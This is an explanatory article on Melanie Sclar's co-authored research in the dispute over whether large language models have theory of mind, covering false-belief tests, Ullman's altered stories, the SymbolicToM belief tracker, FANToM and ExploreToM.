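# Melanie Sclar's work in the debate over whether language models have theory of mind

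## Kosinski's claim and the altered tests that challenged it

Melanie Sclar is a computer scientist who began a doctorate at the University of Washington in 2021. Sclar's résumé lists a position as a visiting researcher at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, from September 2023 to September 2025. Sclar's co-authored papers bear on a dispute that began in February 2023 over whether large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have theory of mind.

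Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and other mental states to others and to reason from them. Psychologists usually test for it in children by telling a story in which a character believes something untrue, then asking what that character thinks or will do. To pass this false-belief test, the child has to answer based on what the character believes rather than what the child knows to be true.

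Two classic versions of the false-belief test recur throughout the dispute. In the moved-object test ("unexpected transfer"), Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Sally will look for it in the basket, because she did not see Anne move it. In the mislabelled-container test ("unexpected contents"), a child learns that a sweet box holds pencils, then has to predict what someone who has never looked inside will expect to find. Children can generally do this at about four or five. Both tests concern first-order belief, which is what a character thinks about the world. A harder question, such as where Anne thinks Sally will look, concerns second-order belief, which is what one character thinks another thinks.

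### Forty stories and a dilemma

The dispute began with Michal Kosinski, a computational psychologist at Stanford's business school. Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave both kinds of test to a series of models, most of them from OpenAI's GPT family. He had shelved the project after early GPT models did badly on a first batch of stories. He tried again in January 2023 and, as he told Gilson (2023) in *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans*, "Suddenly, the model started getting all of those tasks right".

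A model might have memorised the textbook stories, so a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote new ones, twenty of each kind. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, finds it and reads the label. The model had to complete three sentences: one about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, one beginning "She believes that the bag is full of", and one about what Sam, delighted to have found the bag, loves eating. GPT-3.5, the newest model in the first version of the study, completed the first with "popcorn" and the other two with "chocolate".

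Kosinski also swapped the two words to make a reversed story, and counted a task as solved only if the model got all six continuations right. Random guessing between the two words would achieve that once in 64 tries. To check whether GPT-3.5 was merely counting words, Kosinski shuffled the words of one story of each kind 10,000 times. The right pattern of answers then came up 3% of the time for the popcorn story and 11% for a moved-object story, compared with 12.5% by chance.

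In the March 2023 version of the preprint, the first GPT-3, from May 2020, solved about 40% of the forty tasks, GPT-3.5 solved 90%, and the newly released GPT-4 solved 95%. All of these models are now several generations old. Kosinski saw two possible explanations for the results. The models might have developed theory of mind, or something like it, as a by-product of learning language, or they might have passed by exploiting some regularity in language that nobody had noticed. In the second case, psychologists would have to re-examine decades of work with the same tests. If machines could pass without theory of mind, he asked, "how can we be sure that humans cannot do so, too?"

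Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis of New York University soon suggested that GPT had trained on articles about the tests and remembered the answers. Using new stories only partly guards against this, since a model can learn the structure of a story as well as its words. The set also had a more specific weakness, which was that the character held a false belief in all forty tasks. A model that had only learned "in stories like this, the character believes the label" would get full marks. The reversed versions would not reveal this shortcut, because the character is wrong in those too. Researchers call such a pattern a spurious cue, meaning that it predicts the right answers across a set of tests without the reasoning the tests are meant to measure.

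### Ullman's eight alterations

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, targeted this weakness the same month. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) took one story of each kind from Kosinski's materials and made small changes that should not confuse anyone who understands minds. Such changes are called perturbations, and a system that still answers correctly after them is robust. Each of Ullman's perturbations also changed the right answer, because it removed the character's reason to hold the false belief.

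The best-known altered test changes the popcorn story only by adding that the bag "is made of transparent plastic, so you can see what is inside". Sam finds the bag, which is still labelled "chocolate", and reads the label. She can see the popcorn, so she should believe that the bag holds popcorn. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 95% probability of completing "She believes that the bag is full of", and gave "popcorn" 0%.

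In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves it to a box and leaves, and then John comes back. Ullman altered each story in four ways, and the table gives the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to the wrong answer. The second question is what Sam loves eating in the bag story, and where the character will look in the cat story.

| Change to the story | Wrong answer, question about belief | Wrong answer, second question |
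| --- | --- | --- |
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has said it is popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John about moving the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

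The error in the last row is hard to excuse. Mark put the cat in the box himself, but GPT-3.5 still answered that Mark thought it was in the basket.

One result in the second column differs from the rest. When asked what Sam loves eating in the transparent-bag story, GPT-3.5 favoured "popcorn" by 58% to 36%. Ullman first reported a failure here too, but later corrected it because the original prompt had an extra space before "Sam finds the bag". With that space, the model favoured "chocolate", at 53%. A model whose answer changes with an extra space is not robust, but this sensitivity also makes a single wording of a single story weak evidence of anything, including failure. All four cat stories keep the closing line that the returning character doesn't know what happened while away, which fits poorly with a phone call explaining what was about to happen.

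Ullman argues by analogy with multiplication that eight failures should count heavily against a success rate of 90%. Suppose a machine correctly answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, and some people suspect that it has memorised the answers. It then fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be wrong to average these results and conclude that the machine multiplies with better than 99% accuracy. The failure is more informative than the hundred successes, because a real multiplication procedure would work on the new numbers and a memorised table would not.

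The analogy is good but limited. If anything, it understates GPT-3.5's failure, because 213 × 261 is harder than 5 × 5, whereas a transparent bag makes Sam's situation simpler. The analogy also assumes that the altered story requires only the ability that the original requires. The two multiplication problems clearly do require the same ability, but a reader of the altered story also has to work out what Sam can see through the bag, and a model could make a mistake in that step.

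Ullman considered providing a systematic generator of such variations but decided against it because he thought a model could train on the output and pass the tests without anyone knowing what it had learned. He also rejected Kosinski's dilemma, arguing that people judge minds partly by the process behind the behaviour, so a test can be sound for children and still prove little about a machine.

### From eight stories to a test set

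Eight stories and one model were too few to show how common the failures were. To measure that, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested 15 models on 6 tasks in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner.) The results varied widely. Flan-T5-xxl, a fairly small model, scored 96% on questions about the social behaviour of animated triangles and circles. On stories about social blunders, GPT-4 got every question right for only 27% of the stories, slightly worse than always giving the most common answer.

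One of the six tasks was ToMi, a 2019 set of false-belief stories and questions generated from templates. Sclar's group also used variants of it. Unlike Kosinski's set, ToMi includes stories where the character's belief is correct. Shapira and colleagues rewrote thirty ToMi stories in Kosinski's sentence-completion format to make the two sets comparable. GPT-4 scored 87% on Kosinski's set. It answered every question correctly for 20% of the ToMi stories, or 52% when second-order questions were excluded. A gap this large in the same format would be expected if GPT-4 scored well on Kosinski's set partly because his characters were always mistaken.

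They then applied Ullman's alterations across Kosinski's stories, wherever an alteration made sense, which gave a set of 183 examples. For the moved-object stories GPT-4 scored as follows on the questions about belief:

| Version of the story | GPT-4, correct |
| --- | --- |
| Original false-belief story | 97.5% |
| Someone tells the character about the move | 83.3% |
| The question is about the other person | 68.8% |
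| Transparent containers | 0% |
| "In" changed to "on" | 0% |

These percentages rest on only 73 examples across the five rows, but the zeros are still striking because a model that was merely confused would be right about half the time. GPT-4 consistently answered as though the character must be mistaken. An older model, davinci-002, had scored higher on the same items, with 66.7% on transparent containers and 71.4% on "on". GPT-4 therefore did better than davinci-002 on the classic test but much worse on stories that only look like it. A better-learned story pattern explains this much more easily than a steadily growing grasp of other minds.

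Shapira and colleagues also offered less damning reasons for the low scores. People seldom write down the obvious, so text is biased towards surprises, and a story about a character who correctly believes what is plainly visible would be dull. Models trained to be helpful may also treat every detail in a prompt as relevant, including a misleading label. And GPT-4 had to pick an answer immediately in these trials. They thought it feasible that letting it reason in writing first would raise its scores, but worried that such prompting can reveal the structure of the task.

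Shapira and colleagues wrote that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. That standard is stricter than the evidence requires, and people would have trouble meeting it. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) compared models with 1,907 human participants. They found GPT-4 at or above human level on false beliefs, and the human participants also did relatively poorly when the mislabelled container was transparent. The safer conclusion from Shapira's data is that GPT-4's success in 2023 depended on features of the stories that should have made no difference.

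### Kosinski's controls, and his reply

Kosinski posted seven versions of the preprint between February 2023 and November 2024, replacing its title with a neutral one during that time. *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (Kosinski, 2024), the version published in PNAS, used a much harder scoring rule. Each false-belief story now came with three true-belief controls, matched stories in which the character's belief is correct. In the popcorn story's controls, Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label, or the label is accurate, or a cousin phones to say what is in the bag and Sam believes it. Every story also had a reversed version, making eight scenarios per task. Each scenario had two questions, and a model had to answer all sixteen correctly to solve the task. A model that always treated the character as mistaken would solve no tasks, and one that chose between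 two answers at random would solve a task about once in 65,536 tries.

GPT-4 solved 75% of the forty tasks, which Kosinski put at the level of six-year-olds. The children's figure comes from a meta-analysis of 178 earlier studies, not from testing children on these tasks. GPT-3.5 solved 20%, down from 90% before Kosinski revised the test. He attributes the drop to the new controls, but they account for only part of it. GPT-3.5 scored 60% on the revised false-belief stories without the controls, so the fall from 90% to 60% came when he rewrote the stories to meet reviewers' objections.

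The new rule addresses the complaint that the characters were always wrong, and GPT-4's 75% is much better evidence than its earlier 95%. But the new score doesn't refute Shapira's zero scores, because Sam's three controls include no transparent bag, though they do include trusted testimony, which GPT-4 had handled fairly well in the cat-type stories. The claim also became more cautious, and the abstract now refers to "ToM-like ability" that "may have emerged" as a by-product of language skill.

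Kosinski replied directly to Ullman that eight scenarios built from two of the forty tasks were anecdotes. He argued that a few tasks a model cannot solve do not prove that there are none it can solve, or show the ratio between the two. He added that failures, like successes, can have confounding causes. GPT-3.5 might fail a task with a transparent container because it has a poor grasp of transparency, even if it reasons about minds perfectly well.

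The swan and multiplication examples address different claims. If the claim is that models sometimes solve a task by tracking a character's beliefs, Kosinski is right that a handful of failures cannot refute it, and the ratio of successes to failures is worth knowing. If the claim is that models have acquired a general ability, as the title of the first preprint suggested, the ratio settles little, because the dispute is about whether the successes came from that ability or from a shortcut. A failure on a test chosen to distinguish the two is more informative than another success that either could explain.

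Kosinski's revised text also lists the belief tracker that Sclar and colleagues published in 2023 among systems that were built for theory of mind tasks and showed "ToM-like capabilities". In *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, however, Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) wrote that language models "still lack basic theory of mind capabilities out-of-the-box".

Pang, Pang and colleagues responded to the PNAS paper in a July 2025 letter, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* They asked which simpler explanations remained, as researchers do when studying animal behaviour. Because scores had jumped so suddenly, they thought developers had probably trained newer models explicitly on such tasks. Such training should lead models to see false beliefs wherever a story follows the familiar pattern, and they proposed testing for this with a transparent container. They also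 asked for tasks with radically different patterns, since changing the names and objects in an old plot is not enough. They left open that models might have theory of mind, but wanted converging evidence before anyone claims that they do. Kosinski does not appear to have published a reply.

### Which step was missing

Under Pang's proposal, the transparent-container failures of 2023 would already point to explicit training. Pi, Vadaparty, Bergen and Jones (2024) looked for a more exact diagnosis in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. They drew on Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank's suggestion that an altered test can add demands of its own, which hide the ability the test is meant to measure. A reader told that the container is transparent has to fill in several steps that the story leaves out before concluding that Anna believes it holds ice cream: the container can be seen through,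 Anna looks at it while reading the label, and she recognises what she sees. Pi and colleagues added these steps to the story one at a time. If an added phrase raised a model's score, the model had presumably been missing that step.

They used 14 mislabelled-container stories from Shapira's set and sampled 20 answers per story from each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each question had two options, so guessing would score 50%. On the plain transparent-container version, GPT-4 was right about 20% of the time. Adding the explanation "that anyone can see inside of" left its score at 20%. Saying that Anna reads the label and then looks at the container raised it to 40%, and saying that she "looks at the container and recognizes what is inside" raised it to almost 90%. With that last wording, GPT-3.5 rose only to 54%.

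Follow-up versions tested simpler explanations for the jump. Replacing the extra sentence with one of the same length, in which Anna recognises what the label says, brought GPT-4 only to 27%, which suggests that the jump didn't come just from putting distance between the label and the question. Having her "visualize" the contents gave 56%, still far short of 90%, which suggests that mentioning Anna's mind wasn't enough either. The jump appeared in 13 of the 14 stories, and GPT-4 had already been right every time in the other one. This consistency matters because of the earlier double-space episode.

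This result counts against Kosinski's guess that the difficulty was with the concept of transparency, at least for these stories. It also counts against the simplest form of the critics' account, that GPT-4 was only matching the plot of a false-belief story. In that case, one more clause should not have corrected its answers, particularly as the reworded stories resemble Kosinski's originals no more closely than Shapira's did. Some of the failure seems to have come from not inferring that someone who reads a label on a clear tub also sees the ice cream.

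The largest gain is harder to classify. Knowing that a person who looks at something learns what it is could count as common sense about perception, but it is also about the most basic inference in theory of mind, and Pi and colleagues themselves say that such inferences are arguably crucial parts of it. A story that states that Anna recognises the contents already supplies most of the inference about her mind, so the model only has to keep the label from overriding it. Pi and colleagues conclude that the models were doing something more sophisticated than pattern matching but less robust than human theory of mind. They tested only the transparent container, though, and only in the mislabelled-container stories. Nobody in this exchange explained why GPT-4 scored zero when the cat sat on the box.

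## Sclar's 2023 experiments with rewritten stories and a belief tracker

Sclar and five co-authors presented *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* at the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They rewrote stories to see where models fail, built a program that tracks each character's beliefs, and measured how much the program helped. They cite Ullman and Shapira but not Kosinski. Sclar does not appear to have given an interview about the dispute, so readers have to infer Sclar's position from co-authored papers.

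Sclar and her co-authors argue that "simply scaling up models will not imbue them with theory of mind", because this kind of reasoning is symbolic and implicit. They say little to support calling it symbolic. By "implicit" they mean that stories written by people depend on what each character knows but seldom state it, which leaves models few clear examples to learn from.

They also argued against training models on the existing data. Because explicit examples are scarce, researchers generate them from templates, which cover few kinds of events in very simple sentences. A model trained on such stories can learn only the template. They therefore wanted methods that work when a model answers, without further training, though Sclar's later ExploreToM project did fine-tune models on more varied stories. The 2023 experiments test the claim about training directly, but they could not test the claim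 about scale, which was a prediction about models nobody had built yet.

### Faults in ToMi

ToMi was the main set of stories available for such training. Its stories are versions of the moved-object test, but in some of them the second person stays in the room and sees the move. The questions cover the characters' beliefs, where the object really is, and where it was at the beginning.

Some of the second-order questions had the wrong official answer. Earlier researchers had noticed these errors, and Sclar and colleagues corrected them. Ambiguous locations were a subtler problem. In one story, Oliver and Ethan enter the front yard. An object is in a basket, but the story doesn't specify whether the basket is in the yard. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver then moves the object to another container. ToMi's official answer is that Ethan thinks the object is still in the basket.

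Sclar and colleagues showed this story to 20 people, changing only the nouns. When Oliver moved a hat to a box, 80% agreed with the official answer, but only 20% did when he moved an apple to a pantry. A pantry is normally in or near a kitchen, so people seem to have assumed that Ethan would see the apple arrive. ToMi's answer depends on an unstated rule that nobody changes rooms unless the story says so. The sample is tiny, but a 60-point difference is hard to attribute to chance.

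A model that answers "pantry" is therefore marked wrong for agreeing with most people, and a model could get "basket" right just by always naming the object's starting place. Kosinski's critics had mostly worried about undeserved passes, but a badly written test also produces undeserved failures, which researchers can identify only by asking people the same questions. Sclar and colleagues fixed the stories by adding a sentence giving each container's location.

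Other researchers found similar problems. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) also calls some ToMi stories ambiguous and objects to their demands on memory. In *Social World Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out another artificial assumption, that anyone who enters a room immediately knows where every object in it is.

### One graph for each chain of beliefs

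The belief tracker, SymbolicToM, goes through a story one sentence at a time and builds a set of graphs. The nodes are people, objects, containers and rooms, and each link records a relation, such as "celery is in basket". One graph holds the true state of the story. Every other graph holds one chain of beliefs. For example, B(Bob) is what Bob thinks, and B(Bob, Alice) is what Bob thinks Alice thinks.

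What Bob thinks that Bob thinks is simply what Bob thinks, so the program can treat every chain as having the same length, *m*. With *n* characters it needs *n*^*m* belief graphs, which means four for two people at second order and 27 for three people at third order. Sclar and colleagues stopped at second order. For each sentence, the program does the following:

1. A model trained to detect contradictions marks any links in the true graph that the new sentence makes false.
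2. A language model states the result of the action. "Bob then moves the celery to the box" becomes "The celery is in the box", and another tool turns this into a new link.
3. The program finds the witnesses, who are all the characters connected to the new link by any path through the graph. In these stories that means everyone in the room. It deletes the outdated links only afterwards, so that it doesn't lose a witness too early.
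4. It updates a belief graph only if everyone in that graph's chain is a witness. If *W* is the set of witnesses, B(*p*₁, …, *p*ₘ) changes only when every *p*ᵢ is in *W*. Someone who enters a room also gains the true graph's information about that room.

The paper's own example shows why the fourth step matters. Bob is in the room when Alice puts some celery in a basket. After she has gone out, he transfers it to a box. Where does Bob think Alice will look? In May 2023 ChatGPT answered that she would look in the box, reasoning that Bob "would assume that Alice would expect to find it in its new location". The tracker's graphs place the celery as follows:

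| Graph | When Alice leaves | After Bob moves the celery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True state | Basket | Box |
| What Bob thinks | Basket | Box |
| What Alice thinks | Basket | Basket |
| What Bob thinks Alice thinks | Basket | Basket |
| What Alice thinks Bob thinks | Basket | Basket |

Bob is the only witness to the move, so only his own belief graph changes. To answer the question, the program picks out the names in order, fetches B(Bob, Alice) and shortens the question to "Where is the celery?" It gives the language model this question and only the story sentences that the graph represents, which leaves out the sentence about the box.

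On ToMi, the tracker raised GPT-4's accuracy from 64% to 89% on second-order false beliefs and from 36% to 98% on second-order true beliefs. Without the tracker, GPT-4 did worse on true beliefs than on false ones, a weakness that Kosinski could not have found with his first forty stories. The tracker sometimes lowered accuracy. Flan-T5-XXL fell from 63% to 13% on questions about where the object really was, partly because the shortened stories often mentioned only one container and the model then named a room.

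### Three new plots and many new wordings

Sclar and colleagues next wrote three new story structures out of ToMi's existing kinds of sentence, with 100 stories for each:

- **Two rooms.** Two people go through one false-belief episode and then another in a different room, with a different object.
- **Three people.** One person leaves, and another moves the object while the third watches. The mover then leaves too, and the third person moves the object again, unseen.
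- **Four containers.** One person moves the object and leaves just after a second person arrives. The newcomer moves it twice more.

The two-room and three-person stories had only second-order questions, while the four-container stories had both first- and second-order questions. Sclar and colleagues ran these tests once, after they finished developing the tracker. They compared the tracker with GPT-3 fine-tuned on 6,000 ToMi examples and with Textual Time Travel, an older system designed for such stories. On ToMi itself, the fine-tuned GPT-3 scored 98.5% and Textual Time Travel scored 92.3%.

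| System | Two rooms | Three people | Four containers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3 | 51% | 68% | 32% |
| Textual Time Travel | 49% | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 58% | 62% | 97% |
| GPT-4 with tracker | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1% | 0% | 48% |
| GPT-3.5 with tracker | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 86% | 51% | 68% |
| Flan-T5-XL with tracker | 76% | 96% | 100% |

The fine-tuned model's collapse is the paper's best evidence against training on ToMi. The plots also suggest what the model may have learned. In ToMi, a character with a false belief thinks the object is where it started, and *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) found that this is the first container mentioned 98% of the time. Always naming the first container would score 50% on the two-room stories, where it works for one object and fails for the other. The model scored 51%. On the three-person stories, the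 same rule would be right for four of the six pairs of people, or 67%, and the model scored 68%. But the rule would score zero on the four-container stories, so the model can't have been using it alone.

The new stories also contain a spurious cue. In the two-room set, the correct answer is always the place where the object in question started, so a model could score 100% by always giving that location. Flan-T5-XL's 86% without the tracker may come entirely from this shortcut.

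GPT-3.5's scores of 1% and 0% are also misleading because they count refusals as wrong answers. Sclar and colleagues attribute the low scores to these refusals, in which the model replied that the text didn't contain enough information. That is different from answering as if Alice knows about the box. The tracker replaces the question that prompted the refusal with a much simpler one, so part of its 99-point gain comes from getting GPT-3.5 to answer at all.

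Sclar and colleagues also used the three-person stories for third-order questions, such as where one person thinks a second thinks the first will search. GPT-4 scored 26% alone and 100% with the tracker. The fine-tuned GPT-3 scored 76% without the tracker, but a model could score about as well by always choosing the first container, which was the right answer to six of the eight questions.

For ParaphrasedToMi, the group kept the plots and changed the wording. They had GPT-3 suggest alternatives for each kind of sentence and removed bad ones by hand. In the new wording, a character might "slither" into a room, for example. The fine-tuned GPT-3 lost an average of 40 points on false-belief questions, and Textual Time Travel lost 54 points overall. The tracker also made more mistakes, because its tools processed some of the new sentences incorrectly, but it still greatly improved the models'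 answers about beliefs. Some of the losses may come from a flaw in the test, because the accepted substitutes for "entered" include "approached", and someone who has only approached a room may not see what happens inside.

The paraphrased stories remained difficult for some early reasoning models. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) found in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* that OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, answered 99.5% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 28.5% of the true-belief ones, for an average of 64%.

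### Whose reasoning the tracker measures

GPT-4's perfect scores with the tracker are not evidence that GPT-4 was reasoning about minds, because the tracker had already done that reasoning. Under its rules, people see what happens in the room they are in, beliefs last until something changes them, and Bob's picture of Alice's beliefs changes only when both are present. The language model helps turn sentences into links and, at the end, answers a question about where the celery is.

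The result narrows down what GPT-4 lacked on these stories. It could read the sentences and answer a plain question about them, so its unaided errors arose in working out who saw what, inferring the character's belief from that, or setting aside facts the character didn't know. The tracker handles all three steps, so its success can't show which one GPT-4 was failing at.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, tested these parts separately on eight models. The models were fairly good at identifying who had perceived each sentence of a ToMi story, with an average accuracy of 78%. Giving them a correct list of who had perceived what didn't help much with false-belief questions. GPT-4 Turbo got 72% right with the list, slightly fewer than without it, but 99% when Jung and colleagues instead removed every sentence the character had not perceived. Claude 3 Sonnet got 38%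 with the list and 99% with the sentences removed. The main difficulty, at least for these models, was ignoring information the character lacked. Deleting that information is probably the most useful thing SymbolicToM does, though Jung and colleagues suspect that its plainer questions help with true beliefs.

A more radical reading is that such tests hardly measure belief reasoning. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a program to track state, which raised GPT-4o's score from 61% to 88% on stories about people looking for things around the house. Humans had scored 82.5%. They concluded that models lose points on complex tests mainly because they parse and track state unreliably. But their program also records what each person has seen and heard, which is a large part of what most people mean by theory of mind. They also inspected 40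 errors that remained with the program's help, from two sets of stories, and 27 involved reasoning about beliefs, goals or hypothetical situations.

Sclar and colleagues acknowledged that the tracker assumes a story is told in chronological order, and that mistakes by its component tools carry over into the graphs. The tracker also treats everyone in a place as a witness to everything that happens there, so if "Anne is in the USA", it assumes Anne has seen every event in the country. The researchers had no suitable stories for testing a better rule, because the available sets all imitated the Sally and Anne test.

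The witness rule led to errors even on ToMi. When Jung and colleagues used SymbolicToM to label who perceived what, it treated a character's private opinion of an object as known to everyone nearby. They also found it too closely tailored to ToMi's format to apply to conversations. In a later paper that Sclar co-authored, Kim and colleagues similarly list SymbolicToM among methods that are harder to scale because they rely on specific assumptions or worked examples. The basic design has lasted, however. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) also build one character's view inside another's and then ask a plain question about it, but they rely more on the language model to judge who saw what. With GPT-5.4, their method scored 100% on a set of stories with questions up to fourth order.

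### FANToM: conversations that people leave

Stories have a weakness that no change of plot removes, which is that a narrator can give the answer away by writing that Carlos did not see something. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, therefore switched to conversations. They used language models to write 256 conversations of small talk among strangers, with people joining and leaving, and had human workers check them. In one, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away Linda says that her dog is a golden retriever. For each fact that someone missed, there are six types of question:

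- a free-text question about belief, such as what breed Kailey would think the dog is;
- the same question with two answers to choose from;
- a request to list everyone who could correctly answer "What breed is Linda's dog?";
- a yes-or-no version of that request for each person;
- a request to list everyone who knows the fact, once the model has been told it;
- a yes-or-no version of that for each person.

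All six questions depend on working out who was present when Linda mentioned the breed. If a model answers some correctly and others wrongly, Kim and colleagues call its apparent success "illusory" theory of mind. Under their strictest measure, a model gets credit only if it answers every question about the same fact correctly. The version below leaves out the free-text question so that models can be compared with people.

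| Respondent | Choosing the belief | Listing who can answer | Listing who knows | All correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 93.8% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 73.3% | 37.8% | 36.4% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 80.6% | 51.1% | 63.6% | 26.6% |
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned on FANToM | 93.4% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 53.7% |

The human figure comes from 11 students who answered a total of 32 sets of questions. Kim and colleagues considered the yes-or-no questions redundant for people and didn't require students to answer them, so a student needed three correct answers for a set, while a model needed about twelve. This greatly affects an all-correct score, because a model that was right 90% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get all twelve answers right only 28% of the time. GPT-4 was also far behind the students on the lists, which are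 a fairer comparison.

Kim and colleagues concluded that theory of mind "has not yet emerged in any manner" in language models, and suggested that earlier successes on famous tests might come from exposure to those tests during training. This is the most direct statement on the dispute in the work Sclar co-authored in 2023, but it is stronger than the results support. GPT-4's inconsistency is good evidence against a dependable general ability, but its answers were often right, and we can't tell from an all-correct score how it reached them.

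The fine-tuned model's results also complicate the case against training. On topics it had not been trained on, Flan-T5-XL got twice as many complete sets right as GPT-4 did at its best. It still scored well below the students, and the test conversations had the same format as its training conversations.

Scores on individual questions have since risen a great deal. In the English part of *XToM* (2025), a multilingual adaptation, GPT-4o answered about 94% of FANToM's belief questions correctly and Llama 3.3 70B about 97%. Answering every question in a set correctly has remained harder. Zhou and colleagues gave 64 of the conversations to OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which did so for 41.5% of the sets. In *ABACUS* (2026), the newer reasoning model Kimi K3 gave all six linked answers correctly 35% of the time, but that test combined the questions differently, so its score is not directly comparable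 with the others.

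## ExploreToM, a search for stories that models get wrong

The test sets of 2023 did not change after publication, so a newer model could learn them, and anyone who wanted harder cases had to invent new plots by hand. In *Explore Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2025) automated that work with ExploreToM, a program that writes new stories, asks a chosen model questions about them and keeps building on the stories that the model gets wrong. Meta released the paper in December 2024, and the final version appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

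### Stories as lists of actions

An ExploreToM story starts as a list of simple actions. People enter and leave rooms, move an object to another container or room, alter it (by painting a vase, for example), tell someone where it is, or chat about a topic. A language model suggests the names, rooms, object and containers, and ordinary program code handles the plot.

The code keeps three records: the true state of the world, what each person believes about it, and what each person thinks every other person believes. Each action has preconditions (nobody can enter a room they are already in) and a programmed effect on all three records. If Beth leaves the kitchen, everyone in the kitchen learns that she has gone, while anyone elsewhere still believes she is there. The people in the kitchen also know that the others present saw her leave, and they assume that people elsewhere don't know. Because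 the code tracks every belief throughout the story, it can also answer every question about the story without a language model.

ExploreToM is roughly the reverse of SymbolicToM, the 2023 belief tracker, because it generates the events first and then writes them as a story. Its rules about witnesses are richer, though, and allow a character to watch an action in secret or to be in the room but too distracted to notice it.

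An invented example shows the difference. Nina and Omar are in a study and both know that a key is in the drawer. Nina then moves the key to a tin. The table shows where the key is and where each person thinks it is in three versions of the story.

| | Omar has left | Omar has left but secretly watches | Omar is there but distracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True location | Tin | Tin | Tin |
| Nina thinks | Tin | Tin | Tin |
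| Omar thinks | Drawer | Tin | Drawer |
| Nina thinks Omar thinks | Drawer | Drawer | Tin |
| Omar thinks Nina thinks | Drawer | Tin | Drawer |

The 2023 tracker could represent only the first version. In the other two, one person is wrong about what the other has seen, which the tracker's rules don't allow.

Answers generated by code can still be wrong if the rules are unreasonable, as ToMi's rules about pantries were. The ExploreToM researchers therefore answered 100 questions about 12 randomly chosen stories themselves, and their answers matched the program's on 99% of them. This check matters more than it would for an ordinary test, because a search for stories where the model's answer differs from the answer key will also find stories where the key is wrong. The researchers sampled from stories the search had already selected, so the check addresses this problem, though 12 stories is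 a small sample.

### Searching for failures

Writing stories at random would waste most of the effort. In random stories with two people and two moves of an object, 87% contained no question whose answer depended on whose belief it was about. ExploreToM instead adapts A\*, a route-finding method from 1968 that repeatedly extends the most promising partial route. Here the partial routes are unfinished stories, and the program extends the one with the lowest value of

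*f* = *g* + *h*

The first term, *g*, is the model's accuracy on first-order belief questions about the story so far. The second, *h*, penalizes stories that are unlikely to end up meeting the user's conditions, such as having three people and four important actions in a story of at most 15 actions. The program estimates *h* by trying 50 random continuations of the story and multiplying the share that break the conditions by 0.1.

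Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the program is choosing between three ways to continue the story about the key, and asks the model four questions about each:

| Next actions | Correct answers | *g* | Continuations that meet the conditions | *h* | *f* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nina moves the key while Omar secretly watches | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 40 of 50 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Omar goes out and comes back several times | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 10 of 50 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
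| Nina moves the key while Omar looks on openly | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 50 of 50 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

The program would continue with the secret watcher, because Omar's comings and goings are just as hard for the model but use up actions that the story needs for something else. The penalty cannot exceed 0.1, so it mostly decides between stories of similar difficulty. In the real runs, the program added three actions at a time and could evaluate 50 unfinished stories while building each finished one.

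Textbook A\* is guaranteed to find the best route because a route's total distance only grows as steps are added. A model's accuracy can go up or down as a story gets longer, so the guarantee doesn't apply here. The search also gained little over a simpler method, which was to generate many stories from the same set of actions and keep the hardest. With the same number of accuracy evaluations, Meta's Llama-3.1 70B scored only 2 percentage points lower on the stories from the search, which were also 1.6 actions shorter on average. Most of ExploreToM's difficulty therefore seems to come from its wide range of actions and from keeping the stories that models get wrong, and little from the search formula.

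### What 0% and 9% measure

In the conference version's main result, accuracy fell as low as 0% for Llama-3.1 70B and 9% for GPT-4o, both models from 2024. Those are the figures to use, although the abstract on Meta's website, in *Explore Theory-of-Mind* by Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), gives "as low as 5%". (Yu and Dwivedi-Yu are the same person.)

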